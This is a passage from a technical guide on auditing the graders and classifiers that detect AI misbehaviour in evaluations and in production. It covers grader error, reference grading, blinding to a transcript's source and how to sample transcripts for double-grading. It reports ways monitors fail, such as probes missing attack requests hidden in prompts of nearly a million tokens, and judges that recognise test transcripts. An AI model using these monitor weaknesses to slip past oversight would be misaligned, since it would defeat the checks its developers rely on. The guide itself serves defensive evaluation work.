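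Williams and colleagues measured how much graders' access to a model's reasoning mattered, using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had each of three GPT-5-series models write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. Graders then looked for misaligned behaviour, such as fabricated facts, both with and without seeing the models' reasoning. The team compared the resulting rates with those in production. On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

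That result is weak evidence that reasoning is unimportant. The test covered few categories, so it could easily have missed a real effect. It also measured the distance from the production rate, which depends both on the grader and on how well old public conversations represent current use. Without its reasoning, a grader could make more mistakes and still get close to the right total if the extra misses and false alarms cancelled out.

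The average also hides differences between behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the same comparison with five models and found average errors of 3.6 times with reasoning and 4.0 times without. For concealed uncertainty, where a model presents doubtful information as certain, removing the reasoning roughly tripled the error. The reasoning may be the only place where the doubt appears, which would explain the increase. Developers should therefore test the effect of access to reasoning separately for each behaviour they compare. They can do this without human labels by grading the same transcripts with and without the reasoning and counting the verdicts that change.

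Removing personal data can also cause errors. Before grading production conversations, developers usually delete or replace names, addresses and other identifying details. For the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.5 write the final reply, and estimated how often it behaved deceptively. The estimated rate of fabricated facts was higher than for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspected that de-identification was causing false positives for fabricated facts, and that these might affect the two models unequally. It planned to investigate further.

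This could happen, for example, if the software removes a name from the user's message but leaves it in the model's reply. The name would then look invented. A model that repeats more details from the conversation would produce more of these false positives, even though both models' transcripts went through the same process.

Test transcripts are convenient for checking whether de-identification changes the grader's verdicts, because they generally contain no real personal data. The auditor can grade them, run them through the production de-identification software, and grade them again. If more verdicts change than when the grader runs twice on the same text, the excess is due to the altered text. This check takes very little effort, but it may understate the problem if real conversations contain more personal details than the tests do.

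### Content common in one population only

An instrument may work well on most transcripts but fail on a kind that appears in only one population. The auditor should compare the two populations by length, language, subject, format and the model that wrote the replies, then calculate the flag rate within each group. Labellers should look first at groups that have an unusual flag rate and are common in one population but rare in the other. A high flag rate could still reflect real misbehaviour, so it does not by itself show that the instrument is wrong.

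Some content may be missing entirely from either the evaluation or the production sample. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, employee and enterprise traffic, conversations with file attachments, and all use through the API or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An evaluation made up of coding tasks with attached files would have almost no counterpart in their sample, and adjusting the error rates could not make the two comparable.

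**Length.** The worst published failures involve very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues surrounded harmless coding requests with open-source code, producing prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They hid cyberattack requests in long prompts in a similar way. The table compares several of the instruments they tested, each with the same settings for short and long prompts.

| Instrument | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
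|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Probe selected for further study | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The five instruments perform similarly on short prompts. On long ones, the linear probe misses almost every attack because it averages its score over all tokens, and a short attack barely changes the average across hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. Its Youden's J falls from 0.85 to less than 0.01. The MultiMax probe catches every attack in long prompts but also flags 82% of harmless long prompts. Each of its 20 parts uses only the highest-scoring token, and a longer text offers more chances for a harmless token to score highly.

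If production contained many long coding sessions and the evaluation only short prompts, the linear probe would miss misuse in production and the MultiMax probe would flag misuse that wasn't there. The long test prompts are far longer than most real ones, so the errors in ordinary traffic should be smaller. Even so, the table shows that testing an instrument on short prompts reveals very little about its errors on long ones.

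The number of turns can matter as well as the number of tokens. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven language-model monitors on synthetic agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. In the conditions where the monitors could do the task, average performance declined smoothly as transcripts grew longer, but no individual monitor followed that average curve. Two monitors that were nearly perfect on short transcripts were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their results on short transcripts predicted the drop. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of length on the monitor they use.

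Tests are often in English, while people use released models in many languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes that compared one language-model judge with human annotators in ten languages. The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin.

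The most common reason for disagreement was that a response began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, which the judge often accepted. This suggests many of the errors were misses, although a disagreement rate alone does not separate misses from false alarms. Different people annotated different languages, so some of the variation between languages may come from the annotators rather than the judge.

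*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) found similar variation with two other judges. On responses to 50 harmful prompts per language, Qwen Guard agreed with human labels 100% of the time in Korean and 70% in Swahili. For Gemma Guard, the rates were 88% and 64%. With only 50 prompts, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The annotators read Korean translations of every response, so translation errors could have lowered agreement in Swahili without affecting Korean.

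**Subject and format.** *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text to take control of a model. One detector missed many more attacks in code but kept its false positive rate low. Another still caught the attacks in code but produced more false positives on legal text. A combined accuracy score did not show either problem.

Formatting alone can cause errors on this scale. A third detector wrongly flagged 72% of harmless texts wrapped in JSON and 92% of those with a prefix that imitated an authoritative instruction. Evaluation transcripts and production logs often come from different software, which may add different labels and wrappers to the same conversation. Converting both to one format before scoring is a simple way to remove this cause of error.

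**The model that wrote the replies.** A developer may test a new model while production logs still come from an older one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares judges on replies from different models, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would score 50%. On replies to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% for a larger Gemma model. The scores are low partly because another judge had already flagged all of the replies, but the difference between the two models is still a reason for caution. Using replies from the same model in both the evaluation and the production logs avoids this problem.

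A classifier may learn to recognise where a text came from instead of what it contains. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained activation probes to detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. For six datasets with separate test sets, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 percentage points.

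Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could label a prompt correctly by identifying its dataset, without detecting an attack. The model's internal activations contained the information needed to do this, since a separate classifier using features of those activations identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

A production classifier may learn the same shortcut, flagging whatever looks like a test, if its training examples of misbehaviour come from tests and its harmless examples come from ordinary traffic. Its false positive rate would then be too high in the evaluation, and it would miss misbehaviour in production that looked like normal use. To check for this, the auditor can run the classifier on test transcripts that should contain no misbehaviour, such as answers to simple arithmetic questions. If it flags a much larger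 share of these than of ordinary traffic, it is probably responding to the format of the tests.

### Changes over time

Between an evaluation and the production measurement, a developer may update the grader, rewrite the policy, move the threshold or replace the model behind the grader while keeping the same prompt. The auditor should record the version and date of each for both observed rates. A jump in flags on the day of a grader update, with no change to the deployed model, is the clearest sign of a measurement fault.

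In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from earlier cards with the latest ones. OpenAI published the card on September 3, 2026, and corrected the model's health scores on September 22 because of a misconfiguration. It also noted that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added results for the new versions. Two people who quoted the card a month apart could therefore give different figures for the same model.

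The safest remedy is to score both sets of transcripts again with the current grader. Williams and colleagues used recalculated GPT-5 results because the graders had changed since OpenAI first published the results. If rescoring everything is too expensive, a developer can keep a fixed set of old transcripts and run each new version of the grader on it. Because the transcripts are the same, any change in the flag rate beyond the grader's normal run-to-run variation must come from the change in grader. However, a stable flag rate can hide changes in the grader's errors, because extra misses can offset extra false alarms. The errors may also change on new transcripts even if they are stable on the old ones.

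Production traffic also changes while the grader stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that a typical category of misbehaviour varied more between weeks of a single deployment than between one deployment and the next. Updates to the models' hidden instructions and other adjustments may partly explain this. A comparison based on one unusual week could therefore show a gap that would be absent a week later, so the auditor should plot the rate by week before choosing a period.

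Finally, the auditor should check whether the model's reasoning now reveals less about what the model is doing. If it does, a grader that relies on this reasoning may miss more of the behaviour, and its results may indicate an improvement that has not occurred.

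## Choosing the reference grade for both populations

The evaluation grader and the production classifier will make some mistakes even after an audit. To estimate how many, a developer gives reference grades to a sample of transcripts from each population and counts how often the grader and the classifier disagree with those grades. The developer then uses these error rates to correct the observed rates.

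This correction in effect replaces the classifier's standard with the reference grader's, so it cannot remove mistakes in the reference grades. If the sample is representative of production, the corrected production rate equals, apart from sampling error, the rate the reference grader would have found by grading every production transcript.

An imperfect reference can still give a useful comparison if it is equally accurate for both populations, because its errors then only shrink the measured gap on average. If its accuracy differs between them, it can create a gap that does not exist.

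When a behaviour is rare, even an accurate reference can produce more false positives than true positives, so someone has to check its positive grades again before counting them.

### Independent and shared mistakes

Suppose 200 of 10,000 production transcripts contain the behaviour, and the classifier flags 120 of them along with 10 harmless ones. The table compares a perfect reference with two flawed ones, each of which misses 60 of the 200 cases and flags no harmless transcripts. One misses cases at random, so its errors are independent of the classifier's. The other misses only cases that the classifier also missed, which could happen if both miss misbehaviour disguised as fiction.

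| | Perfect reference | Independent misses | Shared misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cases the reference finds | 200 | 140 | 140 |
| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 120 | 84 | 120 |
| Flagged, but harmless according to the reference | 10 | 46 | 10 |
| Classifier's apparent sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 86% |
| Classifier's apparent precision | 92% | 65% | 92% |
| Corrected rate | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

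Both flawed references give the same wrong answer, but independent misses are easier to discover. Independent misses leave 46 transcripts that the classifier flagged and the reference passed, and 36 of these contain the behaviour. A careful reviewer would find all 36 and raise the corrected rate to 1.76%. When the classifier misses the same cases as the reference, reviewing every disagreement recovers none of the 60 missing cases. The classifier also appears much more sensitive than it is, so the developer has less reason to look further.

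To find shared misses, someone with different weaknesses has to grade a random sample of the transcripts that both the classifier and the reference passed. This takes a lot of reading, because in this example only about 1 in 164 of those transcripts contains the behaviour.

False alarms in the reference have the opposite effect, making the classifier look less sensitive than it is. If the reference found all 200 cases but also marked 1% of the harmless transcripts, it would count 298 cases. The classifier would have flagged about 120 of them, so its sensitivity would appear to be 40% instead of 60%.

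### Experts, annotators and models

A panel of experts makes sense when the rubric depends on specialist judgement, such as whether a reply could worsen a user's psychosis. But experts are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability.

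Those figures put a rough limit on how far a developer can trust one expert. If every response has a single right grade and clinicians err independently, equally often in each direction, agreement of 71 to 77% implies that each clinician is right 82 to 87% of the time. A majority of three would be right 92 to 95% of the time. Actual accuracy could be higher or lower, since some disagreements may have no right answer and clinicians with similar training may share mistakes. Agreement would probably also be higher on ordinary traffic than on these difficult conversations.

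Trained annotators cost less, so a developer can afford several grades per transcript. They are a good choice when a careful reader can recognise the behaviour from the rubric, but they may do worse than a model when grading requires a lot of checking. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used a model with web access to pick out factual claims in responses and judge whether they were correct. People who independently assessed the same claims agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the model tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did.

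This is a good reason not to treat human grades as automatically right. It is weaker evidence that the model was accurate, because inspecting disagreements cannot reveal errors that both sides missed. The people also assessed only the claims the model had extracted, so the 75% does not cover any claims it overlooked.

A strong reasoning model with the full rubric can grade thousands of long transcripts, so fewer people have to read users' conversations. Its main weakness as a reference is that it may make the same errors as the classifier. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two classifier-like models with three language-model judges on 5,003 judgements of essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and similar texts. In the cases where each classifier-like model was most confident but wrong according to human labels, the language models repeated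 96.0% of one model's errors and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors were independent, they would have repeated about half.

A developer who used one of those language models as the reference would therefore have counted most of the cheap models' confident errors as correct. More expensive models from the same vendors also repeated the errors. Some of the human labels may be wrong, which would make the models' errors look more alike than they are. The tasks also differ from detecting misbehaviour, so the exact percentages may not apply to it.

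Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The three were 91 to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Statisticians convert such a correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

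For these three judges, the result is 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the same formula to nine judges and gets 2.2. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, so even a unanimous verdict could be mistaken.

The frontier judges' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller open-weight models. A weaker but different grader can therefore help find mistakes the frontier judges share, although the three frontier judges alone still gave the most accurate majority vote on that benchmark. It also matters whether the reference grader comes from the same developer as the model under test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, which inflates the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own provider.

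For most comparisons, the best compromise is to have a strong model grade every transcript and people settle the doubtful cases. These include transcripts on which the model disagrees with the original instrument, transcripts near the severity threshold, and positive grades for rare behaviours. People should also grade a random sample of the remaining transcripts. If they review only the model's disagreements with the classifier, each review either keeps the model's grade as the reference or changes the reference to match the classifier. Review can then raise the classifier's apparent accuracy but never lower it, even if the classifier and the model share many errors.

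### When raters reasonably disagree

Two careful raters sometimes disagree because the rubric allows both answers. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that a yes-or-no question forces a rater who finds both answers reasonable to pick one. People and models may pick differently, and the forced answers do not show which disagreements arose this way.

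Forced answers can greatly distort the estimated rate. Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed online comments that people had rated for toxicity, where one option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". When they assumed that 5% of the raters who chose this option would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable, the estimated rate of toxic comments doubled. A low rate can therefore be very sensitive to how ambiguous cases are treated.

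The problem also affects which judge a developer would choose. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the later version of the paper, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected through standard validation, which requires raters to pick one answer, performed up to 31% worse than judges selected when raters could mark every answer they found reasonable.

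A simple remedy is to add a third option, "either answer is reasonable". In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. With the third option, one rating per item worked as well as three without it. The developer can then calculate the behaviour gap twice, counting the ambiguous transcripts first as misbehaviour and then as harmless. If the gap changes sign, the rubric is too vague to establish the gap's direction.

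### The grading protocol

Reference graders should use the same rubric, severity threshold and unit of analysis for both populations, and should see the same kinds of evidence. If production logs lack the model's private reasoning, the developer has to either remove it from the test transcripts or leave out behaviours that graders cannot recognise without it. The same applies to tool results and hidden instructions.

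The developer then converts all the transcripts to one format, removes file names and labels that reveal their origin, and shuffles the two populations together. Graders' standards often drift as they gain experience, so grading all the tests before the production transcripts could skew the comparison. Shuffling makes any drift affect both populations about equally.

Graders should not see the first score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked GPT-4.1 to re-judge 441 messages that an older classifier had checked for compliance with a messaging policy, and compared its verdicts with human labels. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's 222 errors when it did not see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did.

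Kapetanovic and colleagues also attached wrong labels to messages the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these messages correctly without a label, but switched to the label's wrong answer on 17 of them. The prompts with labels also described the message as a revision, so the label may not explain the whole effect. Even so, showing a reference grader the classifier's verdict is likely to make the classifier look too accurate.

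Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is safer than telling the grader to ignore it, which does not work reliably. That instruction removed the average loss of accuracy in the second experiment, but it did not reduce the bias when GPT-4.1 gave numerical scores on a different task.

Finally, a second grader should score a share of the transcripts from each population without seeing the first reference grade. Running the same model twice measures only its random variation, since it will usually repeat its systematic mistakes. Even retraining may add little. When Hossain and colleagues retrained a judge with a different random seed, the second copy increased the effective number of judges by only 0.11.

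The developer should report agreement separately for tests and production, because a large difference would suggest that the reference is less reliable on one side. The percentage of transcripts on which two graders agree is misleading when the behaviour is rare. If 2% of transcripts contain the behaviour, a grader who marks everything as harmless will agree with a perfect reference 98% of the time. Among transcripts where at least one grader finds the behaviour, the percentage where both find it is more informative.

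### Blinding graders to the source

Removing labels does not hide a transcript's source if the transcript looks like a test. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all traditional evaluations, largely from their format. A developer can rename a file called solution.py, but disguising an exam question or a contrived scenario requires changing the test.

Knowing whether an action came from an evaluation or from production could bias graders in either direction. They might excuse a harmful action in a test because nobody could get hurt, or expect misbehaviour and interpret ambiguous actions harshly. The rubric should therefore include an instruction to judge each action as if the situation were real.

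Recognising the source can also make grades look more accurate than they are. One data set used by Rao and Callison-Burch contains answers to questions from a Reddit forum, some written by Reddit users and others by ChatGPT. A simple rule that used only the source of each answer matched the human ratings 68.1% of the time, and none of the models given the text of the answers did significantly better. Developers should run the same check on their own data by calculating how well "test" or "production" alone predicts the reference grade. A strong association may reflect a real behaviour gap, but it means that high agreement between graders does not prove that they judged the content.

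One check on blinding is to ask graders, after each grade, whether they think the transcript came from a test or production. With equal numbers of each, graders who cannot tell will be right about half the time. This measures whether they recognise the source, but not whether it affects their grades.

To test whether a transcript's stated source affects its grade, the developer can have a model grader grade each transcript twice in separate sessions, once labeled as a test and once labeled as real use. If more verdicts change than when the grader runs twice with identical instructions, the label affects its grades. Human graders may remember a transcript, so the developer can randomly assign different people to see each label.

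Reading the grader's explanations cannot replace this experiment. *Context Over Content* (2026) describes a similar experiment that varied only a sentence telling the judge what its verdict would mean for the evaluated model. The sentence biased the verdicts, but DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 4,560 judgements contained no acknowledgement of it.

If blinding fails, the developer may be able to use more realistic tests. Williams and colleagues took the openings of real conversations and had a model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classed 5.12% of these simulated transcripts as tests, almost the same share as for real production transcripts, so graders would find it much harder to tell the two apart. But such tests contain few of the rare and extreme situations that traditional evaluations cover, so they cannot replace those evaluations.

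### Treating the truth as unobserved

Some statistical models do not need a trusted reference. They treat the truth as unobserved and estimate it together with each grader's error rates from the pattern of agreement between graders. Dawid and Skene proposed a model of this kind for clinicians' assessments in 1979, and Hui and Walter proposed one for diagnostic tests in 1980.

The Hui-Walter model, which *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* explains, uses two tests in two populations. If the two tests were two graders, the model would give the share of transcripts that both flag as:

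share flagged by both = true rate × sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate₁ × false positive rate₂

Similar formulas give the shares flagged by only the first grader, only the second, or neither. The four shares add up to 100%, so each population provides three independent figures, or six in total. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two true rates.

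The calculation requires the true rates to differ between the populations. It also assumes that each grader has the same error rates in both, which rules out the differential misclassification that the developer is trying to measure. Adding a third grader removes the need for the second assumption. Three graders provide seven independent figures in each population, which are enough to estimate three sensitivities, three specificities and one true rate for that population.

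Even with three graders, the basic model assumes that their errors are independent once the truth is known. If all three miss the same 60 transcripts, the data look the same as if those transcripts were harmless, and the model will underestimate the true rate. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why medical tests make related errors: the tests often work in similar ways, and all of them may be less sensitive to mild cases. Language-model graders could have both problems when they have similar training and the misbehaviour is borderline.

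Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five medical tests, including a reference test that missed 35% of infections. Treating the reference as perfect made the other tests' specificity appear 10 to 20 points too low. Models that treated each patient's true infection status as unobserved were much less biased, even when they wrongly assumed that the tests' errors were independent. But models that assumed independence could still be badly overconfident. When the other four tests had correlated errors in infected patients, the 95% interval for the reference's specificity contained the true value in only about 8% of simulations. Allowing for this correlation raised that to about 97%.

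With real data, nobody knows which tests' errors the model should treat as related. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed results from 320 patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection. They estimated the culture test's sensitivity at 60% when the model allowed the other tests' errors to be related only in infected patients, 74% when only in uninfected patients, and 67% when in both. Half of the simulated patients were infected, so a behaviour found in a few transcripts per 100,000 would give these models far fewer positive cases.

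A developer who uses such a model should therefore report the results under several assumptions about shared errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors directly on a small set of examples with trusted labels. If the developer is comparing tests with production, that set has to include transcripts from both, since graders may share different mistakes in each.

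## Drawing the samples to double-grade

The way a developer picks the transcripts for double-grading determines which error rates the sample can reveal.

### Grading only the flagged transcripts

The most common mistake is to double-grade only the transcripts that the instrument flagged. This is tempting because reviewers find misbehaviour quickly there. At a true rate of 2%, about 92% of the production classifier's flags in the earlier examples are correct.

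Grading only flagged transcripts gives a good estimate of precision but not of sensitivity. The sample cannot include a case the classifier missed, so the classifier would seem to catch everything whether its real sensitivity was 60% or 6%.

Large online platforms measure precision and prevalence separately. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates the precision of its enforcement by reviewing a sample of the content it has acted on. It estimates prevalence, the share of all views that were of violating content, by reviewing a sample of all views. Facebook (2021) explained the reason using its "proactive rate", the share of removed hate speech that its systems found before any user reported it. The rate was above 97%, but it did not show how much hate speech the company was missing.

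Adding a few unflagged transcripts does not solve the problem if the developer then pools all the grades. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias, because doctors are more likely to verify a positive test result than a negative one. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. In one version doctors verify every result, and in the other they verify all the positive results but only a tenth of the negative ones.

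| | Everyone verified | All positives and a tenth of negatives verified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diseased, test positive | 80 | 80 |
| Diseased, test negative | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy, test positive | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy, test negative | 810 | 81 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 98% |
| Apparent specificity | 90% | 47% |
| Apparent precision | 47% | 47% |

Precision remains accurate because it depends only on the patients who tested positive, and doctors verified all of them. Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the patients who tested negative, so they are biased when one group is over-represented among the verified patients.

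Begg and Greenes published a simple correction in 1983. It estimates the share of cases separately among flagged and unflagged transcripts, then weights each share by the size of its group:

sensitivity = (flagged share × precision) ÷ (flagged share × precision + unflagged share × missed share)

The missed share is the proportion of unflagged transcripts that contain the behaviour. In Alonzo's example, the two missed cases came from a tenth of the negative results, so they stand for 20 missed cases in all. The corrected sensitivity is 80 ÷ (80 + 20), or 80%.

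The correction can be very large. Alonzo applies it to a study in which doctors used a heart scan to look for coronary artery disease in 487 emergency patients with chest pain. They verified 62.5% of the positive scans but only 6.9% of the negative ones. Among verified patients, the scan had a sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 65.0%, but the corrected figures are 24.0% and 94.4%. No set of verification results for the other 409 patients could have produced the uncorrected pair.

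The mistake is also common among specialists. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals, of which 54% had verification bias.

### Random samples from four groups

The correction works only if, among flagged transcripts and among unflagged ones, the chance of being double-graded does not depend on whether the transcript contains the behaviour. Random selection guarantees this. Transcripts that users complained about, or that an engineer found suspicious, do not meet the condition, however many there are. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption for the standard corrections for a model judge, which treat the double-graded set as a random subset of everything the judge scored.

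Comparing tests with production therefore requires four random samples: flagged and unflagged transcripts from the evaluation, and the same two groups from production. The developer cannot assume that the missed share is the same in both populations, because the double-grading is meant to detect a difference in their error rates.

The groups should come from the same transcripts, threshold and version of the instrument as the observed rates. For each sampled transcript, the developer records its selection probability, which is the number of transcripts drawn from its group divided by the size of the group. A transcript with a selection probability of 1 in 50 stands for 50 transcripts in the analysis. Without these records, nobody can later combine the four samples correctly or add more transcripts to them.

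If reviewers skip a conversation because it is too long or in a language they cannot read, and grade the next one instead, the sample leaves out the transcripts on which the instrument probably makes the most mistakes. It is better to keep the original selection and report how many transcripts nobody could grade.

An evaluation often contains only a few hundred transcripts. In that case the developer can give all of them a reference grade and doesn't need to draw a sample from the evaluation.

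### Dividing the grades between the groups

The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of observations between groups so that the overall estimate is as precise as possible. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, apply his rule to the evaluation of AI models. Each group receives observations in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation within it. For yes-or-no grades, the rule is:

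grades for a group ∝ share of transcripts × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the proportion of transcripts in the group that contain the behaviour. A large group needs more grades because an error in its estimated rate affects more transcripts. A group whose transcripts would almost all receive the same grade needs fewer because each extra grade is predictable.

The table applies the rule to the earlier pair of instruments, with a true rate of 2% on both sides. The last column shows how the rule divides the grades within each population.

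| Group | Share of transcripts | Contain the behaviour | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Share of grades |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Production, flagged | 1.30% | 92% | 0.264 | 0.0034 | 4% |
| Production, unflagged | 98.70% | 0.81% | 0.090 | 0.0885 | 96% |
| Evaluation, flagged | 2.88% | 66% | 0.474 | 0.0136 | 30% |
| Evaluation, unflagged | 97.12% | 0.10% | 0.032 | 0.0311 | 70% |

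About 96% of the production grades should go to unflagged transcripts, even though more than 99% of those transcripts will turn out to be harmless. Unflagged transcripts outnumber flagged ones 76 to 1 and contain 40% of the cases. A small error in the share of unflagged transcripts that are cases therefore changes the estimated true rate much more than a similar error in precision.

Splitting the production grades equally between flagged and unflagged transcripts would require 86% more grades than the rule does to estimate the true rate with the same precision. Assigning 90% to flagged transcripts, as a reviewer looking for examples of misbehaviour might, would require more than nine times as many as the rule. Small departures from the rule matter very little. For example, dividing the grades in proportion to group size, which would give unflagged transcripts 98.7%, would require only about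 5% more.

The best division depends somewhat on what the developer wants to estimate. For estimating the classifier's sensitivity, the best division is about 97% unflagged transcripts. The estimate of specificity depends much more on the flagged transcripts, because they include all the false alarms. If the budget is small, 4% of it may be only a few dozen transcripts, so a minimum of around 100 flagged transcripts is sensible.

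The evaluation grader misses fewer cases and raises more false alarms than the production classifier, so a larger share of its grades should go to flagged transcripts. The same rule divides the budget between the two populations. The products sum to 0.092 for production and 0.045 for the evaluation, so production should receive about two thirds of the grades.

Morikawa and colleagues show that when grades differ in price, the developer should divide each group's product by the square root of its price per grade. If a production transcript cost four times as much to grade as a test, for example because someone first had to remove personal data, the developer should double-grade almost the same number of each.

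The rule requires the proportions the developer is trying to find. These are usually estimated by grading a small pilot sample first, but a pilot can be badly misleading when missed cases are rare. In the running example, a pilot of 50 unflagged transcripts has a 67% chance of containing no missed cases. If it contains none, the estimated standard deviation will be zero, and the rule will assign no further grades to the unflagged group, which should get 96% of them.

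In tests by Morikawa and colleagues, methods that relied on a sparse pilot sometimes had errors more than ten times as large as those from the ideal division. Their own method chooses transcripts one at a time. It draws a plausible value for each group's variance at random instead of using a single estimate. The range of plausible values is wide for a group with few grades, so the method keeps choosing transcripts from that group. On a set of real online comments, the method came within about 8% of the ideal.

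*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) uses a simpler safeguard, adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each group before estimating the group's standard deviation. These imaginary grades affect only the division of the budget, not the final estimate.

Lee and colleagues also recommend a pilot, but they divide the remaining grades between truly correct and truly incorrect answers. This split is difficult in production because the developer does not know which transcripts contain the behaviour until someone has graded them.

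If both instruments can run on the same transcripts, the developer can also group transcripts by whether the two agree. *AB/BA analysis* (2022) does this for two models that detect spoken keywords. Reviewers would have to check the disagreements anyway to decide which model was better, but estimating each model's false positive rate also requires a sample of the cases where both agree. Allocating annotations between the groups by Neyman's rule reduced the number needed by about 24% with no loss of precision.

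### Conversations, users and repeated prompts

These calculations treat every transcript as independent evidence, but replies from the same conversation tend to resemble each other. If a model invents a source in its third reply, it may keep referring to that source in the next ten, and the classifier may miss all of them for the same reason.

The formula for the effective number of judges also applies here, with the replies in a conversation in place of the judges. Suppose reviewers grade 2,000 replies, 20 from each of 100 conversations, and the correlation between grades within a conversation is 0.2. Each conversation is worth about 4.2 independent replies, and the whole sample about 417. Grading one reply from each of 2,000 conversations would give far more information for the same number of grades, although reviewers would have to read more context.

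If the developer picks conversations at random and then one reply from each, a reply in a 20-reply conversation is one-twentieth as likely to be chosen as the reply in a one-reply conversation, so it should get 20 times the weight when the developer estimates a rate per reply. Without these weights, the sample would under-represent long conversations, where many classifiers perform worst.

A single user can create the same problem on a larger scale by running one automated request thousands of times, which can fill a sample with almost identical transcripts. If this is common, the developer should first sample users and then sample conversations from each user. Sampling replies directly is also valid, but the margin of error should account for replies that come from the same conversation or user. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly from ChatGPT traffic and calculated error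 bars as if each reply were independent. This is a reasonable approximation if few replies came from the same conversation or user, but otherwise the error bars are too narrow.

Data collected by convenient methods often comes in groups. To study comments on Reddit, Wei and colleagues picked threads at random and downloaded the replies in each, until they had 100,000 comments or ran out. Comments in one thread share a topic and often the same few participants, so a sample from this pool is less informative about a whole forum than the same number of comments drawn from across it.

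Test replies come in groups too, because developers often run each prompt many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that the wording of a prompt can change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They had another model write 25 versions of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, none of them meant to defeat the tested model's safeguards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewrite. Running 50 prompts 20 times each therefore gives much less evidence than running 1,000 different prompts once each.

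The developer should store identifiers for the conversation, user and prompt with each reference grade, because calculating a correct margin of error requires knowing which transcripts share a conversation, user or prompt. The user identifier can be a random number that replaces the account name.

### Transcripts that nobody may read

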